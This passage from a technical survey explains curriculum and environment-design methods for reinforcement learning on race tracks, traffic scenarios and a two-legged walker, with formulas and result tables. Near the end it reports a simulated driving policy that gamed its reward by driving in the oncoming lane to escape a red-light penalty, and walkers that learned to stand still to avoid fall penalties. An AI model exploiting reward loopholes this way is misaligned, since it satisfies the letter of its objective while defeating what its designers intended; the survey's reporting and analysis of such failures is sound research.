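Here 𝓛_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and c sets the strength of the imitation. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policies agree and grows as they become more different. If the antagonist would turn left 90% of the time and the protagonist only 50%, with right as the only other option, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. The algorithm measures the divergence in situations the protagonist reaches, so the protagonist learns what the antagonist would do there. Only the protagonist imitates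 in one-way cloning, while in two-way cloning the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

The third repair replaces the trained generator with ACCEL's random editor and uses the performance gap between antagonist and protagonist to decide which levels to keep. Mediratta and colleagues ran this evolutionary variant on mazes and on a two-legged walker but not on tracks.

The first two repairs gave these average returns on the 20 circuits, again over ten runs:

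| Method | Without entropy bonus | With entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 498 |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 129 | 386 |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 220 | 641 |
| Robust replay, for comparison | 531 | – |

The scores for PAIRED and robust replay match those from 2021 on every circuit, so they evidently come from the same runs. The published scores for the 20 circuits average 26 for PAIRED and 531 for robust replay, slightly different from the 19 and 534 that the 2021 paper reported.

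The entropy bonus helped more than any other single change. It raised PAIRED from near zero almost to the level of robust replay, and the generator then drew tracks with sharper turns. Two-way cloning added another 143 points, and the combination beat robust replay on every circuit except Mexico, where the two were 15 points apart. The combination did especially well on the hardest circuits, scoring 512 in China compared with 228 for robust replay.

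One-way cloning lowered the score when the entropy bonus was already in place, which is surprising because cloning was meant to help the protagonist catch up with the antagonist. Two-way cloning works better, possibly because it also pulls the antagonist back towards the protagonist and so limits how far ahead it can get. But the two learners need to be similar without being identical, because the generator would get no reward if there were no gap between them.

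Part of the improvement may come from tuning. Mediratta and colleagues searched up to 200 combinations of the strength and frequency of cloning and the size of both entropy bonuses, whereas Jiang and colleagues had searched up to 96 settings for replay. Both teams chose their settings by performance on the Italian, Singaporean and German circuits, which are among the 20 test tracks. Excluding those three circuits hardly changes the comparison, with robust replay averaging 525 and the best version of PAIRED 639.

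In mazes with 25 blocks, agents trained with the entropy bonus and one-way cloning solved 59% of test attempts, compared with 64% for robust replay and 24% for PAIRED. The evolutionary variant did worse than ACCEL in mazes of up to 60 blocks (50% against 61%) and on the two-legged walker. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) includes both kinds of cloning and the evolutionary variant in a comparison on four-legged robots.

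Training a generator by reinforcement learning therefore did not make the collapse inevitable. A trained generator beat well-filtered random tracks when its choices were random enough and the two learners stayed close together. No trained generator had done this in the 2021 experiments.

### Learning a description of the tracks

In *CLUTR* (2022), Azad, Gur and colleagues change what the generator chooses instead of how it trains. They first train a separate network on random tracks to compress each track into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the track from that list. The generator then chooses only a list, which the network turns into control points. This way, the generator doesn't have to learn what a sequence of 12 points will look like as a road while it is also learning which roads suit the learner.

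CLUTR's return on the Formula 1 circuits was 10.6 times PAIRED's when both used the standard regret estimate, and 82% higher when both used the flexible estimate that Gur and colleagues introduced for websites. The first ratio is so large mainly because PAIRED's return was close to zero.

The second comparison, which used flexible regret, is more informative. CLUTR's average was comparable to AttentionAgent's after only 2 million training steps. If CLUTR averaged about 477, PAIRED with flexible regret must have averaged roughly 260. That is about ten times its score with a fixed antagonist, but still below what Jiang and colleagues got from random tracks. Measuring regret against whichever learner does better therefore seems to have prevented much of the collapse, and the learned description added a substantial further improvement.

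### Measuring progress and difference

*Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design* (Li, Li and Varakantham, 2023) introduced MBeDED, which replaces the separate antagonist with the learner's previous version. Both versions drive the new track, and the generator's reward is the current version's return minus the previous version's. The previous version then becomes a copy of the current one, and the current one trains further.

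This prevents the failure in PAIRED, because the two versions are never more than one update apart and neither can stay permanently better than the other. However, the reward measures recent improvement instead of room for improvement. If the learner is stuck, both versions score the same and the generator gets no reward. A similar reward for learning progress had worked poorly for Gur and colleagues' website generator.

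MBeDED also stores tracks and is designed to keep them different from one another. For each track, it selects a few observations that best represent everything the learner observed there, and compares them with the representative observations from the other stored tracks. A new track replaces the most redundant stored track if it is less redundant. MBeDED chooses which tracks to replay using both this measure of redundancy and positive value loss.

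The evidence for MBeDED on race tracks is thin. Li and colleagues ran it five times and show learning curves for the original CarRacing game and the Italian and German circuits, but give no scores for the other 18 circuits. They report that it either avoids PAIRED's collapse or clearly outperforms the other methods.

### CENIE: counting unfamiliar situations

Another way to avoid repetitive tracks is to score each one by how unfamiliar it is to the learner. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) introduces CENIE (Coverage-based Evaluation of Novelty In Environment), which adds this novelty score to robust replay or ACCEL without changing the rest of the algorithm.

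The control points would be a poor basis for such a score. Turning a track by 90 degrees moves nearly all its points to different cells of the grid, but the view moves with the car, so the learner drives through the same bends as before. CENIE therefore looks at what happens during the drive:

1. It keeps the learner's most recent pairs of observation and action in a buffer, with each image reduced to a set of features by a neural network.
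2. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to the buffer. This describes the pairs as a number of bell-shaped clusters and assigns a density p(x) to any pair x, which is high where the learner has often been.
3. When the learner drives a candidate track, CENIE scores the set X of pairs from that drive:

$$\text{Novelty} = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ln p(x)$$

If the pairs on one track are ten times less likely than those on another, the first track's novelty is higher by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The buffer drops old experience, so a kind of bend the learner has not met for a long time counts as novel again. To choose tracks for replay, CENIE ranks them by novelty and by estimated regret, and weights the two rankings equally.

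Teoh and colleagues trained each method for about 5.5 million steps in five runs, and tested it on the same 20 circuits:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Hostile generator | 99 |
| PAIRED | 105 |
| Domain randomization | 214 |
| Robust replay | 392 |
| Replay by novelty alone | 465 |
| DIPLR | 499 |
| Robust replay with CENIE | 553 |

DIPLR is an earlier method that also combines regret with differences between tracks, but it has to compare each new track with every stored one. CENIE compares the new track with a single model, so it needs less computation than DIPLR as the store grows. Adding CENIE to robust replay raised the score on every circuit except Russia, with Monaco rising from 139 to 641. The hostile generator did about as badly as PAIRED even though it could not draw an impossible track, so making every track drivable is not enough to make a hostile generator useful.

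Novelty alone beat estimated regret alone, even though the novelty score ignores reward. Teoh and colleagues also found that the store contained at least as much estimated regret with CENIE as without it. They suggest that the learner's value predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar situations, so novel tracks produce large prediction errors and therefore high regret scores. This fits Rutherford and colleagues' finding that such scores poorly measure what a learner can still learn, since the scores may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

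Choosing levels by novelty can also fail when the environment contains random noise, such as a flickering screen. Every drive would look new, and the method could keep choosing levels that teach the agent nothing. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and cite it as a reason to combine novelty with regret.

### Comparing scores across experiments

CENIE's score of 553 can't be ranked against the 641 of PAIRED with two-way cloning and the entropy bonus, because the experiments are not comparable. Robust replay scored 534 in 2021 but 392 in Teoh and colleagues' version, with the same public code and a similar number of steps. Between the same two experiments, domain randomization fell from 341 to 214, while PAIRED rose from 19 to 105. CENIE scored 161 points higher than robust replay in its own table, and the repaired PAIRED scored 110 points higher in its table. Teoh and colleagues tested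 only the original PAIRED, so the two best methods have not yet been compared directly.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the benchmark for races between two cars, on random Bézier tracks and the same 20 circuits. The first car to reach a tile earns twice as much as the second. A track's difficulty then depends on the opponent as well as the road.

None of these results include ACCEL's editing, which gave the largest gains in mazes. Teoh and colleagues left ACCEL out of their track experiments because they considered editing a race track too complicated. Adding a block to a maze changes only one tile, whereas moving a control point reshapes the road on either side of it. Still, moving one point to a neighboring grid cell would usually produce a similar track, and always a drivable one.

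## Traffic scenarios for driving agents

On a race track, any 12 points produced a loop that a car could drive around. A traffic scenario has more parts, and they have to fit together: a road layout, the position and speed of each vehicle, its destination, and a rule for how it drives. If a generator chooses these parts independently, it may start a car on the sidewalk, put two cars in the same place or pick a destination that no lane leads to. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) found that placing more than a hundred vehicles independently on a small map almost always makes some of them overlap. Their simulator therefore adds vehicles one at a time and redraws any position that causes a collision.

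Other drivers' behavior is harder to specify than their positions. They move while the learner moves, and in many simulators they react to the learner, so the same starting positions can lead to an easy crossing or a crash depending on who gives way. Impossible levels are also harder to recognize in driving than in mazes. A search can show whether a maze has a route to the goal, but deciding whether a driver could have avoided a crash requires assumptions about braking, steering and what the other car would have done.

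Some researchers generate scenarios from parameters, some alter recorded traffic so that it causes collisions, and others choose among recordings without changing them.

### Five settings at an intersection

Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, worked in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic physics and camera images. They wrote their scenarios in Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes. The programmer gives a partial description, such as several cars approaching a four-way intersection, and Scenic samples the details. In their curriculum experiment, the generator chose five settings:

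- the learner's route (straight on, left or right)
- the number of other vehicles
- the speed those vehicles aim for
- whether they keep a safe distance
- whether they obey the traffic lights

The written description determines how the vehicles are placed, so the generator can combine the settings freely, but every scenario is a version of the same crossing.

The training method is a simplified REPAIRED. It has no antagonist and estimates regret by Maximum Monte Carlo. An off-the-shelf optimizer replaces the neural-network generator, proposing settings and receiving the estimated regret of each. The learner also trains on the new scenarios, whereas in REPAIRED it trains only on replayed ones.

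Over 150,000 training steps, the generator moved towards straight routes and fewer, more careful vehicles. The learner earned more reward during training than with replay or domain randomization, as expected if its scenarios were easier. On 12 held-out scenarios, the three methods did about equally well at first, but later performance dropped more with domain randomization than with the other two. These learning curves, from three short runs per method, show that the generator adapted to a beginner, but not that it produced a better driver than replay alone.

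The regret estimate may have pushed the generator towards easy scenarios even when their regret was low. Maximum Monte Carlo averages R_max − V(s_t), the best return so far minus the predicted return still to come. In the mazes the only reward came at the end, but this learner earns rewards at every step for progress and speed. Suppose it earns 1 point per step for 100 steps and predicts its returns perfectly. R_max is 100 and V falls from 100 to 0, so the score is about 50 even though the regret is zero. If it always crashes after 20 steps in another scenario, the score is about 10, although the regret is 80. The formula would therefore rank the mastered scenario above the one where the learner needs practice.

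### Intersections as graphs

*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) also used CARLA but gave the generator much more to choose. It turned each intersection into a graph with nodes at equal distances along the lanes. Each node is empty or holds the learner, another vehicle, or an obstacle such as a parked car or a trash container. Edges connect each node to the next and previous nodes along the lane and to the nodes on its left and right. The program follows these edges from a vehicle's node to find every destination the vehicle can reach. Another edge connects each moving vehicle to its destination and stores the vehicle's target speed and how far from the middle of the lane it drives.

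Because nodes exist only on valid parts of the road, the generator cannot place a car on the sidewalk, and it picks only reachable destinations. It builds a scenario in four steps:

1. It picks an intersection without traffic lights, either a T-junction or a four-way crossing, and starts with it empty.
2. It chooses a starting node and a destination for the learner.
3. It chooses how many vehicles and obstacles to add, their types and their nodes.
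4. It gives each vehicle a destination, a speed and an offset from the middle of the lane.

All these choices are random. The adaptation comes from ACCEL's method of replaying and editing levels, with positive value loss as the score. The store holds up to 1,000 scenarios. Eight times out of ten, the learner trains on a batch from the store, and an editor then makes two changes to each scenario in it. The editor can give the learner a new destination, change the type or speed of another vehicle, or add or remove a vehicle or obstacle. These edits are more local than moving a control point of a race track, since removing a parked car, for example, leaves the rest of the description unchanged.

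The learner drove from camera images and chose a target speed and a sideways offset. Abouelazm and colleagues tested it at intersections it had never seen, with different amounts of traffic. A density of 1.0 means the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles that the scenario allows. The success rates were:

| Traffic density | Fixed training scenarios | Domain randomization | Replay and editing |
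|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 71% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 56% |

Nearly all the failures were collisions. With replay and editing, the agent also learned faster. After a million updates, it succeeded in 50% of attempts at the highest density, compared with 12% with domain randomization.

The lead of replay and editing over domain randomization grows from 9 percentage points in light traffic to 21 in heavy traffic. Its scenarios began with few vehicles and ended with more than the random scenarios contained, so its learner had practised more in heavy traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues did not compare their method with random scenarios that became denser, or with replay without editing, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the edits.

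### Altering recorded traffic to cause collisions

Much of the work on difficult traffic has no regret term. The generator looks for scenarios in which the learner crashes, which makes it a relative of the hostile maze generator. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, give a representative method, closed-loop adversarial training. They start from 500 recordings in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of short recordings of real traffic, and replay them in a simulator called MetaDrive. Before each attempt, the method changes the path of one other vehicle, the opponent:

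1. It keeps the first second of the recording.
2. A model trained to predict traffic proposes several paths that the opponent might take next, with a probability for each.
3. The method retrieves the learner's latest drives in the same scenario, as a guide to where it will go.
4. It scores each proposed path by how likely the path is and how likely it is to hit the learner.
5. The opponent follows the path with the highest score while the learner drives and trains.

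For opponent path i, the score is

$$P_i \sum_{j} P_j\,\alpha^{k_{ij}}$$

Here P_i is the predicted probability of the path and P_j is the probability of the learner's stored drive j. The two vehicles first overlap at time step k, and drives with no overlap add nothing. The factor α, at most 1, gives less weight to later collisions because predictions become less certain with time.

Suppose there are two stored drives, each with probability 0.5, and α is 0.99. Staying in lane has a probability of 0.7 but hits neither drive, so it scores 0. Cutting in has a probability of 0.2 and hits one drive at step 40, so it scores 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.99^40 ≈ 0.067. Swerving across the road hits both drives at step 20 but has a probability of 0.02, so it scores 0.02 × 0.99^20 ≈ 0.016. The opponent cuts in because that scores highest. The prediction model keeps the opponent close to what real drivers do and makes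 the method fast enough to run during training. Zhang and colleagues report that their learner drove more safely on held-out scenarios, both as recorded and with an opponent trying to hit it.

*RCG* (2025) argues that CAT often produces unrealistic opponents because it gives too much weight to closeness to a collision. RCG instead bases its changes to traffic scenarios on the structure of real crashes.

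### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attacks to Curricula* that an opposing vehicle can take a reasonable path and still leave the learner no reasonable response, as when a car comes out of a blind spot and hits the learner from behind. The learner gains nothing from such a crash, just as it would gain nothing from an impossible maze. Repeated unavoidable crashes also make the learner overly cautious and can cause training to collapse.

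Test engineers have the same problem, since an unavoidable crash tells them little about the driving system. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the argument that existing generators mix such crashes with ones the system should have prevented. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) offers a numerical test. It counts a collision as avoidable if the car had at least 5 meters of free space to the side at some instant, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

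$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5$$

where v is the car's speed in meters per second and a = 6.5 m/s² is its assumed maximum braking. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), d_stop is 14.8 + 1.5 = 16.3 meters. If a truck pulls out 10 meters ahead and there is no room to swerve, a car at that speed cannot stop in time. The formula leaves no time to react, so it makes some crashes look more avoidable than they are. Read literally, "at some instant" would also include the seconds before the truck pulled out, when the road was still clear.

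Mei and colleagues put the condition into the generator's objective, so the generator minimizes the learner's return only over scenarios in which some policy can score above a safety threshold. Since nobody can check every policy, they use a rule-based expert driver in place of the best one. The generator is trained on pairs of scenarios to favor those that are dangerous but that the expert can resolve. A separate network predicts how likely the current learner is to succeed in each scenario without simulating it, and training favors scenarios suited to the learner's ability. The method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baselines, and its learners crashed less and completed more of their routes in both normal and hostile traffic.

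With the condition in place, seeking collisions comes close to maximizing regret if the expert earns about the same return in every permitted scenario, for the same reason as in Gur and colleagues' chain of states. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2024) describes a method even closer to PAIRED, in which the generator is also a driver, called the teacher. In simplified form, the teacher's reward for a scenario is 1 if only the learner crashes, 0 if both or neither do, and −1 if only the teacher does. An unavoidable crash therefore earns a reward of 0, like an impossible maze in PAIRED.

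### Selecting from recorded traffic

In a recorded traffic scene, the road, the vehicles and their destinations already fit together because they all come from the same real scene. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, leave the recordings unchanged and choose which ones the learner practises on. Their method, CL4AD (Curriculum Learning for Autonomous Driving), brings prioritized level replay to GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of traffic scenes at once on a graphics processor.

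GPUDrive takes its scenes from the Waymo dataset, which has about 100,000, each nine seconds long. One policy controls up to 64 vehicles in a scene, so it learns by driving among copies of itself, which is called self-play. Each vehicle sees the area within 50 meters and tries to reach the place where the recorded vehicle ended up. It earns a reward of 1 for getting there and loses 0.75 for hitting something and 0.75 for leaving the road. A crash does not end the attempt, so the vehicle can still reach its goal.

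The usual way of training in such simulators is to draw scenes at random with equal probability. CL4AD instead ranks scenes by score and gives a scene of rank r a replay weight of

$$r^{-1/\beta}$$

Earlier work set β between 0.1 and 1. At β = 1, the top-ranked scene is 100 times as likely to be sampled as the hundredth. Koprulu and colleagues found that values of 2 or 4 worked better. At β = 4, the top scene is only about three times as likely to be sampled as the hundredth, so their curriculum mildly favors high-ranked scenes while still sampling from the whole training set.

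### Seven scores for a traffic scene

Koprulu and colleagues compared seven scoring functions, four from earlier work and three of their own. Each combines the results of all the vehicles the policy controls in a scene.

| Score | What it measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Average magnitude of the advantage | Size of the prediction errors, good or bad | Regret estimate |
| Positive value loss | Errors in which things went better than predicted | Regret estimate |
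| Maximum Monte Carlo | Gap between the vehicle's best return in this scene and its predicted return | Regret estimate |
| Learnability | p(1 − p), where p is the share of vehicles that reach their goals | Success |
| Learnability-hard (new) | p(1 − p), counting only vehicles that reach their goals without crashing or leaving the road | Success |
| Distance error (new) | How far the vehicles are from their recorded positions | Realism |
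| Action error (new) | How much their steering and acceleration differ from the recording | Realism |

If six of eight vehicles reach their goals, p is 0.75 and learnability is 0.19. The stricter version counts only vehicles that reach their goals without crashing, so if two of the six crashed on the way, p falls to 0.5 and learnability rises to 0.25, its maximum.

Training with the success scores moved towards scenes with few vehicles, while training with the regret estimates moved towards crowded ones. Learnability favors the emptier scenes when it is measured across vehicles, because one failure matters more there. One failure among two vehicles gives a score of 0.25, but one among 50 gives 0.02. The average magnitude of the advantage treats a crash penalty as a large error, so scenes with many crashes score high whether or not the learner can improve on them. This score also did worst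 in the smallest experiment. Maximum Monte Carlo was the most reliable of the regret estimates, probably because it relies on returns the vehicles achieved. It may have been biased towards easy scenes in Brunnbauer and colleagues' experiment, but that bias should be much smaller in GPUDrive, where rewards are sparse.

The two realism scores speed up training even though they do not measure what the learner can still learn. Early in training, a vehicle that strays far from its recorded path usually cannot drive yet, so the distance is a rough measure of difficulty.

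### Faster training, and a simple rule that kept up

With 1,000 training scenes, replay reached a 99% success rate on unseen scenes a billion steps earlier than random sampling, and in 77% less time. These figures imply that random sampling needed roughly 1.3 billion steps and replay 0.3 billion. With 10,000 scenes, replay needed over 55% fewer interactions when it scored scenes by Maximum Monte Carlo or action error. With 80,000 scenes, learnability improved sample efficiency by 72%. Computing the scores and choosing the scenes took about 1% of training time.

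Koprulu and colleagues also tried four fixed rules, which preferred scenes with many vehicles, few vehicles, fast vehicles or vehicles far apart. At 1,000 scenes, replay reached 99% in 66% less time than the many-vehicle rule. At 80,000 scenes, the many-vehicle rule did as well as replay, while the others did no better than random sampling. A curriculum that adapts to the learner was therefore unnecessary at the largest scale, at least by this measure, though the result rests on only two training runs. One possible reason is that crowded scenes stay difficult for longer in self-play. As some vehicles learn to drive better, their paths change and create new conflicts for the others.

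The 99% figure is easier to reach than it sounds, partly because goals in the test scenes are only about one second of driving away, which leaves the vehicles little time to crash. GPUDrive sets each vehicle's goal at its last recorded position, and Waymo's public test recordings leave out the future part of each scene because other researchers use them for a prediction contest. Koprulu and colleagues also chose the replay settings for the smallest experiment by how quickly each setting reached high success on the test scenes. Random sampling has no such settings, so it could not benefit from this tuning.

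Random sampling eventually reaches the same performance as replay. Koprulu and colleagues took their training settings from *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the 2025 agents had already completed over 99% of their goals across thousands of Waymo scenes. The evidence for replay concerns how efficiently training reaches that level.

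### Less human driving, and scenes that cannot change

Koprulu and colleagues evaluated their final policies with metrics from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compare simulated traffic with recorded traffic. The table shows some of the results on 150 test scenes, with the policy driving all the vehicles. Higher is better in the first two columns and lower is better in the last.

| Training | Overall realism | Off-road score | Distance from recorded path |
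|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 0.832 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Random sampling | 0.689 | 0.901 | 10.28 |
| Replay, Maximum Monte Carlo | 0.657 | 0.804 | 9.20 |
| Replay, distance error | 0.652 | 0.783 | 9.58 |
| Replay, action error | 0.631 | 0.724 | 9.40 |
| Replay, learnability | 0.628 | 0.685 | 10.10 |

Replay lowered overall realism with every scoring function, and most of the loss came from the measures that compare vehicles with the map. Speeds and accelerations were about as realistic as before, and the vehicles ended up slightly closer to their recorded paths. Koprulu and colleagues explain the lower realism by the fact that random sampling stays closer to the distribution of the recordings. Choosing scenes by a realism score didn't help, because it changed what the learner practiced but still didn't reward it for driving like a person. *SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human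 behavior as one of the main obstacles to putting self-play drivers on real roads, because such drivers may be unable to coordinate safely with people.

CL4AD also cannot create new scenes. Its curriculum represents each scene only by an identification number. Moving one block in a maze gives a similar maze, but scenes with consecutive numbers may have nothing in common, so changing the number just draws another recording. Koprulu and colleagues say that ACCEL would need an operation that moves, adds or removes vehicles or changes their goals, while keeping the scene drivable. PAIRED and REPAIRED would need a generator that specifies these details itself. Abouelazm and colleagues' graphs make this possible for CARLA's intersections, but GPUDrive has no equivalent so far.

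### GIGAFLOW: random scenarios at very large scale

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple took nearly the opposite approach from a curriculum. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, generates traffic at random, without recordings or hand-designed scenarios. It randomly stretches, skews and flips eight synthetic maps, which have 136 km of lanes in total. It then places up to 150 vehicles at random and gives each one a random size, series of destinations and set of reward weights.

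Differences in reward weights make the vehicles behave differently, so no generator has to specify how the other cars behave. The weights determine how heavily a vehicle is penalized for collisions, running red lights or leaving its lane, so the same policy can drive cautiously in one car and recklessly in another. Each vehicle observes its own weights but not those of the others, so it has to cope with drivers whose intentions it cannot see.

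A full GIGAFLOW training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. It costs less than $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total. The resulting policy beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, which uses the Waymo recordings. It had not trained on any of the benchmarks' recordings, although its maps were altered versions of CARLA's. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. Many of the others began with vehicles already overlapping. In GIGAFLOW's own simulator, with every vehicle set to drive safely, it went more than 3 million km between incidents.

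More training clearly helped. In one test, a blocked highway forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 10 billion training steps, cars in the far lane sometimes merged successfully, and after 100 billion they all did so reliably. Many of the harder skills appeared only between 100 billion and a trillion steps, whereas CL4AD's experiments ran for two billion.

GIGAFLOW still has some features of a curriculum. Because the other cars run the same policy, traffic becomes more competent as the learner does, which *TerraZero* (2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. GIGAFLOW also drops up to 80% of the training data, keeping the moments at which the learner's estimated advantage is largest in magnitude. The original replay method averages the same quantity to score a level. Unlike CL4AD, which selects scenes before simulating them, GIGAFLOW selects from moments it has already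 simulated.

### How far the two results agree

An attempt to follow GIGAFLOW's approach suggests that random scenarios alone are not enough. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two small networks by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, each for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. One is a Deep Sets network similar to GIGAFLOW's, and the other is a Transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

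| | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of driving in training | 630 | 57 | 9,500 |
| Network parameters | 0.6 million | 0.6 million | 6 million |
| CARLA driving score (leaderboard test routes) | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| Waymax collision rate | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

A shortage of driving in training only partly explains why both policies fell far short of GIGAFLOW. The Deep Sets policy drove 11 times as much in training as the Transformer, yet scored about the same in CARLA and crashed twice as often in Waymax. Sisask and colleagues traced many of the faults to the rules of their simulator. The simulator did not penalize ignoring stop signs, because the researchers wanted the car to stop only when it had to yield. Its red-light penalty applied only to the lane entering an intersection, and the Transformer learned to get around the light by driving in the oncoming lane.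 More random scenarios or a curriculum would have done little to correct that, because the maneuver earned full reward wherever it worked.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues show that training on varied random scenarios can produce a strong driver when simulation takes very little compute per step. They did not compare this with a curriculum over scenarios, so it is unclear whether a curriculum would have reached the same level sooner. Koprulu and colleagues make that comparison, but they stop training after two billion steps, use nearby goals, and do not show that the curriculum produces a better final driver.

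Whether the approaches conflict depends on how the saving from replay grows with the length of training. GIGAFLOW runs 4.4 billion steps an hour, so a fixed saving of a billion steps would shorten a ten-day run by about 14 minutes. If replay instead kept saving 55 to 77% of the steps, the run would take between two and five days. The savings in CL4AD did not shrink steadily as the number of scenes grew from 1,000 to 80,000, which gives some support to a proportional saving. But the length of training hardly changed in those experiments, and in the largest one, favoring crowded scenes did just as well.

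## Obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker

An obstacle course for a simulated walker is defined by only eight numbers, whereas a traffic scenario has many parts that must fit together. Any eight numbers within their limits produce a course, but many of these courses are impassable. The mazes also had this problem, but the race tracks did not.

The walker comes from BipedalWalker, a task in the same Gym collection as CarRacing. It has a two-dimensional body with a hull and two legs, and it must get from the left end of a course to the right. At each step the learner receives 24 numbers: ten distances from a simulated laser sensor, and 14 readings about its own body, such as joint angles and speed. It then sets the torque of four motors, one at each hip and knee. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, give the reward per step as

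$$r = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if the walker falls} \\ 130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{angle} - 0.00035\,\text{torque} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here Δx is the distance moved forward and Δangle is the change in the hull's tilt. The reward is dense, as on the race tracks. A good walker scores a little over 300 on a whole course. An attempt ends when the walker finishes, falls or reaches 2,000 steps. Researchers usually count a course as solved when the walker scores at least 230.

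The eight numbers describe the obstacles:

| Feature | Numbers | Easy setting | Largest value | One edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 2 (lowest and highest) | 0 to 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Pit width | 2 (lowest and highest) | 0 to 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Stair height | 2 (lowest and highest) | 0 to 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Stairs per flight | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Ground roughness | 1 | random, up to 0.6 | 10 | random, up to 0.6 |

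The program uses a random seed to draw the height of each stump and the width of each pit from these ranges. The same eight numbers can give many courses, so a level is the eight numbers plus a seed.

The limits are wide. Gym's difficult version of the task, Hardcore, has stumps up to 2 high, pits up to 3 wide and a roughness of 1. Liu and Chen (2026) note in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* that a significant portion of the full space is inherently unsolvable.

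### Why walkers learn to stand still

In the walker task, a fall subtracts a third of the reward for a whole course, so an agent early in training can score higher by not trying. In the mazes, a failed attempt scored zero, the same as doing nothing.

Suppose a course is worth 300 points and a wide pit lies 60 points from the start. A walker that stops at the edge keeps its 60 points. If it jumps and lands safely, it can gain up to 240 more, and if it falls it loses 100. Jumping raises its expected score only if it succeeds more than 29% of the time (100/340). If a second pit that the walker cannot cross lies 30 points further on, the first jump has to succeed 77% of the time. A walker that rarely clears pits therefore scores more on average by stopping, so the reward gives it no incentive to keep trying to jump.

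Wang and colleagues trained walkers from scratch on single courses with wide pits, rugged hills or high stumps. The best scores in five runs were 18, 40 and 14, respectively. In one recording, the walker lowers a foot to the bottom of the first pit and balances there until time runs out.

Positive value loss is likely to miss a walker that always stops at the same pit. The walker's return matches what its value function predicts, so the score is close to zero, even though a better walker might earn 240 points more.

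### POET: a population of courses and walkers

Wang and colleagues' answer was POET, which predates the regret-based methods. It keeps up to 20 courses at a time, each paired with its own walker, and starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. From the courses whose walkers score at least 200, it makes up to 512 altered copies, each with slightly changed numbers and a new seed.
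2. It discards every copy on which the walker scores below 50 or above 300. From the rest it adds a few to the population, preferring those least like the courses it has already had. The oldest courses make way for them.
3. Each walker trains on its own course. The training method, evolution strategies, tries 512 randomly altered copies of the walker's network and moves the network towards the copies that scored best.
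4. At intervals, every walker tries out every other course. If it beats the resident walker, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of it takes the resident's place.

The window from 50 to 300 serves the same purpose as regret in later methods, since it excludes courses that are too hard or already mastered. But it is a rough filter and depends on the scale of this reward. If an impassable pit lies 60% of the way along a course, a walker that stops there scores about 180 and one that falls in scores about 80, and both scores are within the window. That course would never produce copies, because its walker cannot reach 200, but it would take up a place in the population until newer courses pushed it out.

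The transfers in step 4 were essential. In one run, the walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle along without fully standing up. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, the improved walker returned to the flat course and replaced the shuffling one. After 3,000 iterations, the upright gait scored 349 there, while a shuffling walker trained for as long without transfers scored 309.

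Wang and colleagues called a course extremely challenging if its stumps reach at least 2.4, its pits at least 6 and its roughness at least 4.5. POET created and solved such courses in all three of its main runs. With transfers switched off, it solved none. The researchers also tried a direct curriculum with the same amount of training, which started on flat ground and raised these values step by step towards those of one of POET's courses. It often reached the easier targets but fell well short of the hardest ones.

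POET produces a set of specialist walkers. Each has practised on one course with one seed, and the method doesn't require it to handle any other.

### Terrain drawn by a small network

The main runs used only five of the eight numbers that describe a course, and left out stairs. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) found in *Enhanced POET* that these numbers could describe only a limited variety of courses. They counted the courses that were new, neither too easy nor too hard for any walker so far, and eventually solved. In the original POET, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 iterations because the algorithm had few new combinations of stumps, pits and roughness left to find.

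A small neural network replaced the numbers that had described the terrain. It takes a horizontal position x and returns the height of the ground there. Evolution starts with very simple networks, which produce flat or sloping ground, and gradually adds nodes and connections, making the terrain more intricate. In principle, such networks can produce any landscape.

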